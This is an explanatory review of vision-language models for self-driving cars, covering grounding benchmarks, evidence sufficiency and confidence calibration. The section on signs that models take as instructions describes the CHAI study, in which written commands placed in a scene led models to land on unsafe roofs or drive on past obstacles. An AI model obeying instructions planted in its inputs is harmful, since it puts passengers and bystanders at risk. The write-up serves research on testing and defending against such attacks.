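Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) states that its mass-produced cars now run MACH VLA, a vision-language-action model that combines perception, prediction and planning and uses lidar as well as cameras. XPENG, another Chinese carmaker, says its VLA 2.0 responds faster because it goes from vision to action without first translating the scene into language. XPENG trained it to recognize oddly shaped vehicles, steer around accident scenes and yield to small animals at night, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are also building end-to-end networks.

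Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast component, which merges camera, lidar and radar data, with a slower vision-language model for rare scenes. The vision-language model is trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The car runs smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

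Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. The company therefore uses them for "hints", and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo competes with the companies it criticizes, and it gives no failure rate for the models in these statements.

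### Answers about pictures the model never received

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether driving models that describe the road in words base their answers on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about what nearby objects are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how it will move. They tested 12 models under 17 conditions: clear images, 15 kinds of simulated problems such as fog, darkness and lost frames, and no visual input.

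The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving. Each question had three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% with clear images.

| Model | Clear images | No image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
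| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o did as well without the picture as with it. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and a model can guess from this that a car in the middle of the front view is probably going straight ahead. The steep drops at the bottom of the table are appropriate, because a model without a picture should fall to chance or decline to answer. On four-option questions about the movement of the car carrying the cameras, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. It was guessing in both cases, so the small difference is little evidence about its use of images.

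Earlier benchmarks hid the problem in several ways. For example, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's movement in the dataset DriveBench builds on, so a model could score well by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers.

Written answers are harder to score. Common measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. DriveLM, a model fine-tuned on driving questions, did very well on these measures, largely because it had learned the usual phrasing. Using another language model as the judge was better, but only if the judge had enough information. One answer scored 86 out of 100 when the judge had only the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. Without images, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on the open-ended questions.

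Advice to keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians suits almost any road, so it reads well whether or not the model used the picture. In one example with simulated motion blur, GPT-4o wrote that the car was driving fast and received full marks because that matched the reference answer. The researchers think the blur itself prompted the answer. Detailed descriptions can also be wrong. In an example from *VERDI* (2025), the model OpenEMMA described a bus travelling ahead of the car as oncoming and reported a dashed line where there was only a painted kerb.

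The models could often detect that an image was damaged, but their answers seldom mentioned it unless prompted. When Xie and colleagues named the damage in the question, most models became less accurate. This was partly because they began to respond that they could not determine the answer, which would be more useful in a car than a lucky guess.

Newer open models have the same weakness. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six of them yes-or-no questions and found that they often gave confident driving advice without an image. All six scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, whereas detectors do worse at night. This is probably because "yes" is usually the right answer at night to questions such as whether to use headlights. Moondream, which answered "yes" too readily, scored 80% at night and 37% on clear days.

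The researchers also turned clear scenes into fog, rain or snow, and the models changed their answers in only 13% to 39% of cases. Some answers should have stayed the same, such as the colour of a traffic light, so these figures are not error rates.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked models each question twice, once with enough evidence to answer it and once with something essential removed, such as earlier frames or another camera's view. Five open models answered in 30% to 71% of the cases where they should have abstained because evidence was missing. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had the evidence, but it answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only 1% of the questions.

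Training two models on such pairs cut their unsupported answers to below 2%. Their accuracy also rose when the evidence was sufficient, so they had not simply learned to refuse. However, the test removed evidence in the same ways as the training, so the models might abstain less reliably when fog or a dirty lens hides something.

### Signs that a model takes as instructions

A model that reads text can also be misled by it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with short written commands in the scene and measured how often GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, made the decision the attacker wanted. Unlike adversarial patterns, these signs are legible to people and work through their meaning. Each cell in the table shows how often the model made the attacker's choice, first without the sign and then with it.

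| Task | Type of test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a safe roof for a drone to land on | Simulated images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | Simulated images | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Choosing a car's next action | Recorded street images | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Stopping for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Physical, small robot vehicle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
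| Stopping for an obstacle, sign beside the route | Physical, small robot vehicle | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

The results in the first three rows come from images not used to design the signs. InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's driving action in a third of cases even without a sign. In a further simulation of the drone's whole approach, it landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

Only the robot tests were physical. They took place indoors and used printed signs, a small vehicle and a second one as the obstacle. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but recommended driving on because the sign suggested that it was safe. The study did not test a car on sale or a model trained to resist such signs.

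Software could delete all text from the image, but the car would then miss real instructions, such as a road worker's handheld sign. Accepting commands only from approved people is impractical on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation. A separate check on the planned path, like the one Waymo describes, could block a command to drive into an obstacle if another sensor had measured the obstacle. It would help less against a sign that sends the car down the wrong street.

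### Where broader knowledge helps

A vision-language model could in principle describe a painted wall as a wall because, unlike a detector trained only to find pedestrians and vehicles, it has learned about posters, billboards and murals. Yao and colleagues used that kind of knowledge to choose between two depth estimates. But GPT-4V did poorly on CODA's unusual road objects in 2024. The 2026 benchmarks use mostly ordinary road scenes, so they don't show whether current models would recognize a road painted on a wall.

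Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, measured how much language helps with driving. Language made a difference on only a small fraction of routes, but on those it could greatly improve or worsen the result. They added a small network that decides, frame by frame, whether the driving model should generate language before choosing an action. This worked better than using language all the time, raising the success rate on a simulated driving benchmark by 8.9% and making the model about 2.5 times faster.

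A model's response time would also matter at a painted wall. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres per second, so a correct description that arrives two seconds late may be useless.

### What confidence means for a written answer

A written answer has no single equivalent of the confidence score that a detector attaches to each box. Researchers use at least three substitutes, which can give conflicting results.

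Token probabilities are the closest equivalent to a detector's score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Nine are routine words with a probability of 0.99, and one, the choice between "parked" and "moving", has a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.94, which looks high even though the model was evenly split on the only word that mattered. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.46, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, and a fact that can be worded several ways has its probability split among the wordings. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) averages probabilities in the same way for models whose tokens stand for movements instead of words. It cautions that training ties these probabilities to the next action, not directly to whether the whole task will succeed.

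A model can also state its certainty, for example by writing "9 out of 10". *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state one number for what it saw (v) and another for its reasoning (r), and combines them as

confidence = 2·v·r / (v + r)

With v = 0.2 and r = 0.9, the result is 0.33, while a plain average would give 0.55, so good reasoning can't make up for a poor view. But the stated confidence may have little to do with the particular answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written reasoning and measured how far its stated confidence shifted. Its confidence in what it had seen barely moved in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training with VL-Calibration. Such a model could be well calibrated on average and still give no warning about a particular image.

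The third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are "stop", the confidence is 0.8. This measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In DriveBench, LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage, so repeated sampling would have made it look certain.

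*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on driving questions. The researchers, some of them at Mercedes-Benz, added glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions to the images. The table shows how glare affected answers to 1,117 questions about street scenes, such as how many objects of a given kind are present.

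| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, glare | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7% | 63.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Nvidia Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8% | 22.0% |

Qwen's calibration error was larger than its accuracy, which is possible only if it was mostly overconfident. If it was overconfident at every score level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or 42.1 + 49.5 = 91.6% on the original images and 29.5 + 63.4 = 92.9% under glare. Glare reduced its correct answers by nearly a third, while its confidence stayed about the same.

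The effect of glare depends on the questions. On multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, glare changed each model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Answering these questions also requires knowledge of driving, which glare does not affect.

Mammen and colleagues also tested an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the relevant part of the image contributed to the answer. They used AUROC to measure how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones, with 50% being no better than chance. For Qwen on the street scenes, the AUROC was 67% on the original images and 60% under glare. Alpamayo, which Nvidia designed for driving, had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error on the original images, but the score's AUROC for Alpamayo on those images was only 51.7%, so it gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.
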